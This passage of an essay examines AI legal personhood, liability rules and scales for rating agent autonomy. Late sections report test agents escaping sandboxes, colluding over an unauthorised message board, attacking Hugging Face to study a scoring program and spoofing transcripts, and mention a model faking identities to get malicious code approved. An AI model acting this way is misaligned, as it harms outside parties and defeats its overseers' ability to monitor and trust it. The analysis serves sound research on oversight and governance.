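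### Moral agency, a legal device and a shield for makers

The dispute over electronic persons combined a claim about what robots are with claims about what a legal status would do. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects*, separate the two. The ontological argument is that the law must treat a machine as a subject because of the machine's own properties. The functional argument is that the law should grant a machine a status if doing so would serve some purpose of the law better than the alternatives.

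Bertolini and Episcopo reject the ontological argument. Present machines have what they call weak autonomy, the ability to choose without supervision how to perform a task. But moral responsibility requires strong autonomy, the ability to choose one's own ends, along with an awareness of what is morally at stake. They add, much as Johnson and Verdicchio do, that penalties cannot deter a machine that does not fear them.

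They also think the responsibility gap is only apparent. Parents may have to pay for what a child does, and employers for what an adult employee does, although both have far less control over a person than a producer has over a machine. They answer the objection that learning systems are unpredictable by treating training as part of development. On their view, a producer must not sell the product until it has learned to work safely, and should not sell it at all if it never becomes predictable. This duty is sensible, and the argument is enough to justify making producers liable, but it does not show that producers really are in control.

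Under the functional argument, an entity can be a legal person without being a moral agent, as companies are, and legislators can choose which rights and duties it has. This weakens the open letter's argument from human rights, since Parliament had proposed a status for paying damages, not one that gave robots the rights of human beings. The expert group noted that a legal person could in theory have only obligations. Such a person would be useless to victims, however, because it could not own the money needed to compensate them.

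The main problem with electronic persons is where the money to compensate victims would come from. The expert group considered a fully autonomous car that was liable for its own accidents. Somebody would have to pay the car's insurance premiums or provide it with assets. If the assets were too small, victims would pursue whoever benefited from the car, and courts would come under pressure to look behind the "electronic veil", as they sometimes do with companies. If the assets were large enough to compensate victims as well as existing rules do, the car's legal personality would be a formality. Bertolini and Episcopo argue similarly that if a robot earned fees, the fees would in effect be a tax on its users, and a fund or an insurance scheme could spread the cost just as well.

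They nevertheless consider it a mistake to rule out legal personality for every kind of system. A software agent that trades on capital markets might be easier to supervise if a register recorded what it may do and whom it represents. Personality might also help keep assets separate or simplify transactions. In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they similarly questioned the group's radical exclusion of electronic personhood. Their case for particular uses is reasonable, although a legislature could require a register of trading programs without making the programs persons. Avila Negri is more sceptical in *Robot as Legal Person*, and criticises pragmatic proposals for taking the corporation as their model too readily.

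Whether makers could use electronic personhood to escape liability depends on how a legislature designs the status. Noel Sharkey, a robotics researcher who signed the letter, told Raconteur that the status "could allow companies to slime out of their responsibilities". Parliament had not said that makers would be free of liability once a robot became an electronic person. It did suggest limiting the liability of those who paid into a fund, but that limit would protect them whether or not the robot was a person. A law could also make a robot liable while keeping its maker fully liable, though the robot's liability would then add little except another source of compensation.

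Ordinary company law may already provide much of the protection from liability that electronic personhood would offer. Bayern (2016) argues that limited liability companies in the United States are flexible enough to serve as legal "containers" for software, so that a program could in practice buy and sell property, sue and be sued without fundamental legal reform. If he is right, refusing to create electronic persons does not prevent somebody from putting a risky program inside a company with very little money.

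### Fourie's eight combinations

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) classifies agency by its nature (moral or legal), its mode (individual or collective) and its bearer (human or non-human). Fourie sorts the resulting eight combinations by how widely people accept them.

| Nature | Mode | Bearer | Example | Fourie's classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
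| Moral | Individual | Human | An adult who can be blamed | Conventional |
| Legal | Individual | Human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Legal | Collective | Non-human | A corporation | Conventional |
| Moral | Collective | Human | A nation blamed for an atrocity | Contested |
| Legal | Collective | Human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
| Moral | Collective | Non-human | A corporation with moral obligations | Contested |
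| Legal | Individual | Non-human | An animal, or possibly an AI system, with legal standing | Controversial |
| Moral | Individual | Non-human | An AI system that can be blamed | Controversial |

Electronic persons belong in the seventh row, but many critics criticised them as if they belonged in the eighth. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent, but wants to keep the question of legal agency open because of a series of incidents in 2026. In one, which the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities during a cybersecurity test and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. Fourie argues that one cannot always attribute such behaviour to a particular human decision. Legal agency for the system might then add accountability, but it should never replace the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers.

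The incidents support this less than Fourie suggests. To hold a company strictly liable, a court needs to know whose system caused the harm, but not which human decision led to it. The corporation in the third row could therefore be liable even when nobody in the first two rows is to blame. Fourie also defers the harder questions of how a system could bear duties and what should happen if it breaks them.

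The typology separates legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, a legal person's ability to change rights and duties by acting. A newborn baby has legal personhood but not legal agency. Bertolini and Episcopo point to nearly the reverse case, in which someone who concludes a contract on behalf of a principal does not need full legal capacity as long as the principal has it. On this view, software that books a flight can bind its user to pay for the ticket without being a legal person.

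### The rules that legislators adopted

The EU addressed liability for defective machines in the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers had long disputed whether software was a product under the old rules. The new directive lists software as a product, whether the user installs it or accesses it over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

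An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider its ability to go on learning after its sale. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise later from software updates within its control, or from the lack of updates needed for safety, much as the expert group had recommended.

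Complex software makes a defect and its causal link to the damage difficult to prove, so the directive eases the burden of proof. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant has shown that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. It can also usually escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for systems that behave in ways their makers did not expect.

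The Commission had meant to pair this directive with an AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of information about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault-based claims remain subject to the law of each member state.

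California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. They may still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and the fault of other people.

Companies sometimes try something like the forbidden plea. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, the airline in effect argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

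The Californian rule reverses the 2017 inference, because its drafters mention autonomy only to exclude it as a defence. A defendant can still partly restore that defence by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what such an unpredictable system would do. The bill leaves courts to decide how often this argument succeeds.

### One burst pipe under each approach

Suppose a letting company uses a software agent to run the heating in a block of flats and instructs it to reduce the energy bill. To save money, the agent switches off the boiler's frost protection, which nobody told it to do. On a very cold night the pipes burst. Leila, a tenant, breaks her wrist on the wet stairs and loses her furniture, at a cost of €12,000. The company that runs the ground-floor café loses equipment worth €20,000.

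If the agent were an electronic person with a fund of €10,000 and nobody else were liable, the two victims would have to share the fund. Leila would receive €3,750 if it were divided in proportion to their losses. A fund of €50,000 would compensate both victims in full, but the developer or the letting company would have supplied the money, and Leila could have claimed from them directly.

The expert group would have let her do that. It thought smart-home appliances were generally too harmless to justify strict liability for the operator, but it favoured treating autonomous technology like a human helper when somebody uses it in place of one. The letting company would be liable for the agent as it would for a caretaker who had turned off the frost protection. Under Parliament's 2020 draft, assuming the heating agent was not high-risk, the company could avoid paying by proving it had taken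 due care, for example in choosing and monitoring the agent.

Under the new Product Liability Directive, Leila can sue the developer. A court would probably find that people are entitled to expect heating software not to let the pipes freeze, and she would not need to explain how the agent reached its decision. The directive covers her injury and the damage to her furniture. The café cannot use the directive, which compensates only human beings and excludes property used only for professional purposes. It would have to rely on its contract or on national law, and might have to prove that the letting company had been careless. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive could have helped claimants in such cases.

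If the block were in a Californian ski resort, Leila could sue both companies, and Assembly Bill 316 would stop either from arguing in its defence that the agent had acted by itself. She would still have to establish a ground for liability, such as negligence or a defective product. The letting company might reply that no reasonable landlord would have expected the agent to change the frost protection.

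Classifying the agent does not determine who carries the risk, so somebody has to decide that in each version. The size of the fund, the burden of proof and the kinds of damage covered affect Leila far more than the classification does.

### Positions that remain

Several writers accept that software can act for people but hold the people responsible. Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, defines delegated agency as apparently goal-directed behaviour that humans have authorised and constrained for specific purposes. Because he thinks artificial systems lack moral agency, he assigns responsibility to the people who design them and delegate to them, as Johnson and Verdicchio do in their account of triadic agency.

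Radanliev develops this through stories of artificial servants, including Talos, the guardian of Greek myth with a single weak point, and the Golem of Jewish folklore, which its human master could override. He asks what authority people delegated to each, how they could interrupt it, and how it failed. The same questions apply well to the heating agent. The company gave it authority to reduce costs, perhaps no one was watching that night to interrupt it, and it failed because its instructions omitted the safety of the pipes. But old stories cannot show how modern systems behave, and a general rule that humans are responsible does not determine how much the developer and the landlord should each pay.

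Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin come closer to a usable rule in their 2024 essay *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many legal rules, such as those on defamation and some crimes, depend on what the defendant intended. If AI programs have no intentions, people might escape such rules by using a program to do what they would otherwise do themselves. Ayres and Balkin propose to judge the program's behaviour by objective standards, such as reasonable care, or to presume that it intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies behind the program would be liable, and they should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

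Under this approach, a court would ask whether a reasonable caretaker would have switched off the frost protection in that weather, without inquiring into the agent's mind. The word "agent" suggests the comparison with a human acting for a principal. The comparison is harder to make when no human does the same job, or when software performs a task far better than people do but makes mistakes no person would make.

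In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter go further. They argue that the law should impose duties on AI agents themselves, and that developers should design agents to refuse to break important laws even when a user tells them to. They worry about an "AI henchman" that commits crimes for its principal. They would treat AI agents as legal actors that have duties without necessarily having rights, which falls well short of full legal personality.

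Such duties are meant to prevent the flood. They would not compensate Leila, since the agent still has no money. If housing law obliged the landlord to keep the flats safe, the heating agent would have to respect that obligation while it tried to lower bills. Bertolini and Episcopo's objection that machines do not fear penalties has less force here, because compliance would come from training and design. But a legislature could get much the same result by requiring developers to build agents that obey the law. The proposal's distinctive benefit is that it specifies the agent's duties in a form that engineers can test.

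Official discussion of full legal personality has continued. In July 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales published *AI and the Law*, a discussion paper about whether existing law can deal with autonomous and adaptive systems. The commission was concerned that sometimes no person would be liable for harm, and it raised separate legal personality for some AI systems as a potentially radical response. It published the paper to prompt debate and did not recommend any reforms.

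The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) enacted laws that deny personhood to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. A more detailed bill in Ohio, House Bill 469, was introduced in 2025 and went to a House committee. It would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property and serving as company directors or managers. The bans on owning property and managing companies are the most relevant to liability, because they could obstruct the kind of software-run company that Bayern described. Denying personhood to a program does not by itself remove the legal personality of a company that the program runs.

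## Scales of agency for general-purpose AI agents

A statute that grants or denies personhood puts every AI system into one of two groups. Some researchers want finer distinctions, so that a customer-service chatbot and a program that rewrites a company's software can be treated differently. They have proposed scales that measure how much agency a system has or compare systems in several respects.

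### Between a narrow and a broad notion

In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) argues that two familiar notions of agency fail to distinguish AI systems from one another. Longin holds that no AI system is an agent under the narrow notion, Davidson's causal theory of intentional action, because the mental states it requires must arise within the system itself and AI systems get theirs from developers. The broad notion is the minimal agency of Barandiaran and colleagues. They doubted that artificial systems could have it, but Longin thinks all AI systems do, because each one is distinct from its surroundings, uses computing resources to change them, and pursues a goal that somebody gave it. Under this notion, a humanoid robot and a piece of diagnostic software are agents to the same extent.

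This reading of minimal agency is too generous. Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to generate its own norms, and a programmed goal does not meet that condition. The complaint still holds against looser definitions from computer science, such as Franklin and Graesser's, which counts a thermostat as an agent.

Longin proposes a graded concept of agency, with the broad notion at the bottom, the narrow one at the top and further levels between them. For one middle level he borrows the "minimal theory of mind", which Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly developed to explain how young children and other primates keep track of what others believe without a full concept of belief. A system at this level connects others' movements with goals, records where it encountered an object, and uses these records to predict behaviour. Programs built on a "belief-desire-intention" model come close.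 They store information about the world and can cooperate, but Longin thinks they fall short because they do not attribute goals to what they observe.

Understanding others is a reasonable requirement for a care robot, but it is a poor guide to the danger from a share-trading program, which could ruin its owner without modelling what other traders want. A single scale also cannot represent a system that is strong in one respect and weak in another.

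### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions instead of one line. Atoosa Kasirzadeh works at Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind. They compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and looked for what the definitions have in common:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control.
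- Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it.
- Goal complexity depends on how many steps and choices a goal involves, and on whether the agent has to balance several aims or respect constraints. Setting a country's interest rate is a more complex goal than switching off a light.
- Generality is the range of tasks and domains in which the agent works well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel concede that some of the seven definitions do not mention it.

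None of these requires mental states like a person's.

Two papers from 2023 had already broken agency into parts. Alan Chan and colleagues, who were concerned with the harms of "increasingly agentic" algorithms, listed underspecified instructions, direct impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI treated "agenticness" as a matter of degree that depends on the complexity of the goal and the environment, adaptability, and how independently the system carries out its task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite both papers and add levels from 0 to 5, adapting those for autonomy from the SAE scale for cars.

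| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its principal dictates | Has no goal, so is not an agent | Can do no task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does several tasks; the principal stays engaged and ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions | Masters a family of similar tasks, such as board games |
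| 3 | Does most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it outside them | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them difficult | Works in most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Also creates goals of its own and interprets vague ones | Does every cognitive task that humans do |

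Efficacy takes two steps to work out, because it depends on what the agent can do and on where it does it. An agent may only observe its environment, or have a minor, intermediate or comprehensive impact on it. The environment may be simulated, so that people can often reset it. It may be mediated, meaning that the agent affects the real world only through people who act on its output. Or it may be physical, in which case the agent handles objects itself and may do something irreversible. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the two in a matrix:

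| Environment | Only observes | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

One medical AI might suggest treatments to a doctor, while another administers them through connected devices. If both have an intermediate impact, the first is at E.3 and the second at E.4, even if they run on the same model and make the same choices.

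The matrix has no clear place for an agent that acts directly on live computer systems, though much of the work people now give to AI agents is of this type. If an agent deletes a hospital's appointment records, the environment is not simulated, because the records are real. The action is not mediated, because no person had to carry it out. By the definition, it is not physical either, because the agent touched no tangible object.

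### Four old profiles and a newer one

A system's ratings on the four dimensions form its agentic profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems:

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

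AlphaGo chose its own moves, but people started and ended its games, and it could affect nothing except the game. ChatGPT-3.5 could discuss almost anything but could affect the world only through its readers. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also operate a browser and call other programs. Waymo's driverless taxi has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four, but it can only drive. The profiles show why a single ranking from less to more agentic would be misleading, since the taxi is more autonomous than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but less general.

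Of the rated systems, only Waymo's service is still a current product. Newer models have replaced both language models, and AlphaGo no longer competes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives useful detail about a more recent system, Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have not rated it, but their tables suggest ratings of A.3, E.4, GC.4 and G.3 for Claude Code as experienced developers used it in early 2026, with automatic approval switched on.

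Claude Code gets A.3 for autonomy because it did most of the work but left important decisions to the user. When it stopped of its own accord, the most common reason, in 35 per cent of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. By default the user has to approve every action, and with that setting the rating would be A.2. It gets GC.4 because it has to divide programming jobs into many parts and put them in order. It gets G.3 because it mostly writes software, but the model behind it can also handle language and analysis. The efficacy rating is doubtful. "Physical" is the nearest fit because Claude Code can make lasting changes to real systems without a human intermediary, but a rater who preferred "mediated" would give E.3.

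Each dimension has its own safeguard in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's proposal:

- Autonomy determines how closely people should supervise the agent. A periodic review may be enough at A.1, while A.4 may call for continuous monitoring and a way to override the agent.
- Efficacy determines how strict the safety requirements should be. Basic controls may do for an agent in a contained simulation. One that drives a car or runs critical infrastructure needs an impact assessment and comprehensive safety measures.
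- Goal complexity determines how to check that the agent is doing what people want. A tester can compare a program's summaries with summaries written by people, but an agent with long-term plans may need other AI systems to help evaluate it, or methods for examining its internal reasoning.
- Generality determines whether the rules should belong to one sector or apply across many. It also bears on how many kinds of job the agent might replace.

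The advice on goal complexity is the most distinctive. A regulator who considered only risk might demand more testing of a dangerous agent without noticing that the usual tests don't work when nobody can judge the result. The other three safeguards are closer to what a careful engineer would do anyway. Such an engineer would assess the possible damage before letting software control a power station, even without a rating of E.5.

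### The user's role as a measure of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat agency and autonomy as properties that can be adjusted separately. They define agency as the capacity to form and carry out an intention, using "intention" loosely enough to cover software. Agency grows with the tools an agent has. Autonomy is the extent to which developers have designed the agent to work without its user. A program that can only call a calculator but processes figures all day unsupervised has less agency and more autonomy than an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback.

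Developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, so even a very capable agent can have little. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by what is left for the user to do, and require at least one control at each level.

| Level | The user's role | What the user does | Required controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Makes the plan and calls on the agent for help | The user manages the plan, and the agent acts only on request or with approval |
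| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Either side can hand over control, and both can see progress |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | A way to give detailed feedback |
| L4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Requests for approval, with conditions that the user can set |
| L5 | Observer | Watches the activity log | An emergency off-switch |

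The user may be another AI agent, so the levels also apply when one program delegates work to another.

The two schemes can lead to different advice about the same agent. Suppose a company uses a coding agent to repair its online shop. The agent plans each repair, tests it on a copy of the shop, and asks a developer for approval before the change goes live. Feng and colleagues' scheme puts this agent at L4, where the main requirement is that approval requests work well and the main worry is that a bored developer will approve them without reading them.

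The company now gives the agent a tool for editing the customer database, but its edits still need the developer's approval. The developer's role is the same, so the agent remains at L4 with the same required controls. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, its autonomy is also unchanged, but its efficacy has risen. Their scheme therefore recommends an impact assessment and stronger safety measures, which might include a limit on how many records the agent can alter at once. This limit would protect customers even if the developer approved a bad change.

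If the company instead keeps the old tools and drops the approval step, both autonomy ratings rise, but the advice differs again. An L5 agent must have an off-switch, which is the user's only way to intervene. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want supervision to increase with autonomy, so they would recommend continuous monitoring and a way to override individual decisions. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its abilities are limited and its behaviour is reliably aligned with what people want. Feng and colleagues also think that the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but their table defines L5 without specifying what would make such an agent safe.

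A company could reasonably use both schemes. Feng and colleagues give designers much more guidance on how to involve people, but they don't define levels of agency, the other property they treat as adjustable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of efficacy could fill that gap.

Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit an agent to an independent body with evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. The body would test the agent and issue a certificate for that combination of model, tools and environment. Buyers and other agents could then read the certificate. One of the arguments for certificates also shows a limit of the levels. Some AI companies' safety frameworks treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent might lack this ability only because it has to wait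 for a simple approval, and would then be about as risky as an L5 agent that has it. In that case, a buyer who relied on the L4 certificate would underestimate the risk.

### Agreement between raters

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned the ratings in their profiles themselves and report no test with independent raters. Some ratings are easy to dispute. They put AlphaGo at E.1 because it could not change the rules of go or affect anything outside the game, yet they also say it had complete mastery within that domain. A rater who counted this mastery as comprehensive impact in a simulated environment would choose E.3.

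The best evidence about agreement comes from a different, simpler scale. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rated agents by reading the code that controls them without running it, which is cheaper than a live test and gives the agent no chance to do damage. They looked at applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework in which language models converse with each other and use tools. Raters scored each application low, middle or high on five attributes. Two concern impact (the actions the agent can take and the environment it runs in), and three concern oversight (how the agents in the system interact, when they consult a human, and how well people can observe them).

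Some of these attributes are easy to find in the code. Each AutoGen agent has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score on this attribute, meaning they never consult the user. Eight got the highest score for actions because they can execute arbitrary code.

Three researchers scored all ten applications. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure that is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. It varied a great deal between attributes:

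| Attribute | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Interaction between agents | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Observability | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |

Raters agreed least about actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which are hard to assess from the code. This casts doubt on ratings of efficacy, which depend on what an agent can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales would probably produce less agreement, since they have six levels instead of three and leave the rater to decide when an impact stops being minor. Ten applications and three raters are too few for a firm conclusion.

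Some cases are hard to judge even on the attributes with better agreement. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways to find information. They think the answer might depend on which actions require approval.

Feng and colleagues object that code does not show how an agent and its user interact in practice. They suggest running the agent on a set of tasks, first without help and then with increasing help until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level of autonomy. But this procedure partly measures ability, which they wanted to keep separate from autonomy. A weak agent designed to run alone would fail the first round and be given a lower level, although its design gives the user nothing to do. The level would also change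 if the tester chose easier tasks.

### Adding up the levels

A company with four ratings may want to combine them into one score. This is difficult because the levels are ordinal, like places in a race. The runner in second place finished after the winner, but could have been a second or an hour behind.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not add up the levels in their profiles, and nobody should, because the ranking by total depends on how the levels are numbered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's levels add up to 13 and Waymo's to 14. If we relabel the third level of generality as 5, and the two above it as 6 and 7, the levels stay in the same order, but Claude's total rises to 15 while Waymo's stays at 14. The definitions give no reason to prefer either numbering.

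Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix implicitly adds two scores. If minor, intermediate and comprehensive impact count as 1, 2 and 3, and the three environments as 0, 1 and 2, every level above E.0 is the sum of the two numbers. An agent that completely controls a simulated world therefore has the same efficacy, E.3, as a robot that has a minor effect on a real room. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix a heuristic and say that the weights may need adjusting. A regulator concerned about injuries would have to adjust them a lot, because no amount of control over a simulation can physically injure anyone.

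Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, rate systems from 0 to 3 on eight dimensions and explicitly add the ratings within two groups of four. "Cognitive agency" covers knowledge, reasoning, self-improvement and alignment with norms, and "environmental agency" covers perception, interaction, mode of operation and use of context. A system with at least 6 of the 12 points in a group has high agency of that type. Microsoft's Copilot Agents, which carry out repeatable office tasks, have 5 points for cognitive and 6 for environmental agency, which makes them "task agents". One more point for alignment with norms would make them "complex agents", although their rating for reasoning would still be zero.

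That result is odd because a point for ethical awareness makes up for an inability to plan, and because better behaviour moves a system into what sounds like a more worrying category. The typology is useful for comparing products one dimension at a time, and Wissuchek and Zschech offer the two-part version only as an example of how to simplify it. Instead of combining the ratings, a regulator could set a separate minimum or maximum for each dimension. For example, a rule could require human approval for any agent at E.4 or above, whatever its other ratings.

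### Usage and changes of tools

Profiles and certificates describe an agent as its developers have set it up, but users may run it differently. Anthropic examined millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026 to see how much independence people give its agents. It measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes by early January, then fell somewhat.

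The increase over those months was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released a new model, so greater ability was probably not the only cause. People may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work. Anthropic also reports that only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than about 42 minutes. It contrasts this with an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle, but acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a human would need, and a fast agent might do five hours of human work in much less time.

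The data also show why it is hard to assign a user one role. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and this rose to more than 40 per cent among people with about 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Instead of approving each step, they intervened when something went wrong. These users fit neither the approver nor the observer role on Feng and colleagues' scale, since an observer can only watch the agent or switch it off.

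Anthropic also studied 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. Claude rated each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Automated system checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. This supports keeping autonomy separate from efficacy, because an agent can be highly independent and almost harmless. Averaging the scores, however, treats the steps on each scale as equal. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the actions, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible.

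These figures are reassuring, but they come from one company, whose own model did the rating. For privacy reasons, Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand, and it could not tell whether some of the riskiest actions were real or part of a test. The model also rated each action in isolation, so a series of harmless steps that added up to something harmful would have received low scores. Anthropic has since built on the measures in a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

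An agent's profile no longer holds when its tools change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that access to other programs, a memory or a new method of reasoning can change several ratings at once, even when the underlying model stays the same. They recommend reassessing agents regularly in each setting where people use them. Feng and colleagues' certificates would lapse whenever the tools or the environment changed, although renewal could be quicker after a minor update.

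This is right in principle but hard to do in practice, because Claude Code improves daily, according to Anthropic, and a user can switch off approvals in a moment. A certifying body could keep up only if it approved a range of settings in advance and the developer kept the agent within that range until it passed a new test.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI let three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on a shared message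 board nobody had authorised.

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. There were about 1,200 of them in separate sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to isolate software (Greenblatt, 2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR also found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, an average of nearly 60 each, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main motive, as METR reconstructed it, was to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

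A rating made before the test would have put one of these agents at A.4 or A.5 for autonomy, because it worked without a person approving each step. Its environment would have counted as simulated, so its efficacy would have been E.3 at most, and more plausibly E.1 or E.2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that basic controls may be enough for agents in such environments. Feng and colleagues likewise say that careful development of L5 agents may be justified in a sandbox that keeps the consequences from reaching the outside world.

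Both pieces of advice depend on the sandbox. A rater who enters "simulated" in the matrix is recording the operator's intention rather than a measured property of the agent. Once the agents could affect a real company, their efficacy was much higher than the rating, although their model and task had not changed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention in a footnote that safety researchers doubt whether confinement will hold for very capable agents, but their levels do not account for that doubt. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents.

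The rating would also have missed the other 1,199 agents. None of the four dimensions represents how many copies are running or whether they can communicate. Cihon and colleagues scored how an application organises exchanges among its own agents, but not how an agent interacts with other agents once it is in use. Feng and colleagues did consider groups, and expected that a system made up entirely of L5 agents might communicate very little, which would make it hard to steer. If the agents in the test were at L5, the difficulty in July was nearly the opposite, because they communicated a great deal through a channel their operators had not provided.

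One could rate the whole group as a single agent, much as Soltanzadeh does with an air-defence unit, but before the test the agents seemed to be separate and were supposed to have no contact. A shared profile also could not have predicted which agents would join the attack, because the roughly 500 that didn't may have had the same ratings as the 700 that did.

Goal complexity would have been the most helpful dimension. An agent that can form its own subgoals may decide to study the scoring program to get a better score, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that simple comparisons of instructions with results are inadequate for such agents. A high rating for goal complexity would have been a reason to examine how the agents pursued their scores as well as the scores themselves, although it would not have shown which subgoals they would choose.

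Activity logs, the observer's only source of information at L5, are also less dependable than the levels imply. noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Spoofing would also affect any measurement of autonomy that relies on an agent's own record of its work.

METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to determine, among other things, whether different copies of a model colluded and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Developers could test similar questions before an incident by running many copies at once, looking for contact between them, and rating efficacy on the assumption that the sandbox fails. They would then have rated the July agents as software loose on live computer systems, the environment that the matrix leaves out.

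## Autonomy in the EU AI Act and in government frameworks for AI agents

The scales for AI agents are voluntary, but autonomy also appears in binding law, most prominently in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sets rules for AI that companies sell or use in the EU. A statute can mention autonomy without changing anyone's legal duties. A useful test for each mention is whether those duties would be different if the legislators had left it out.

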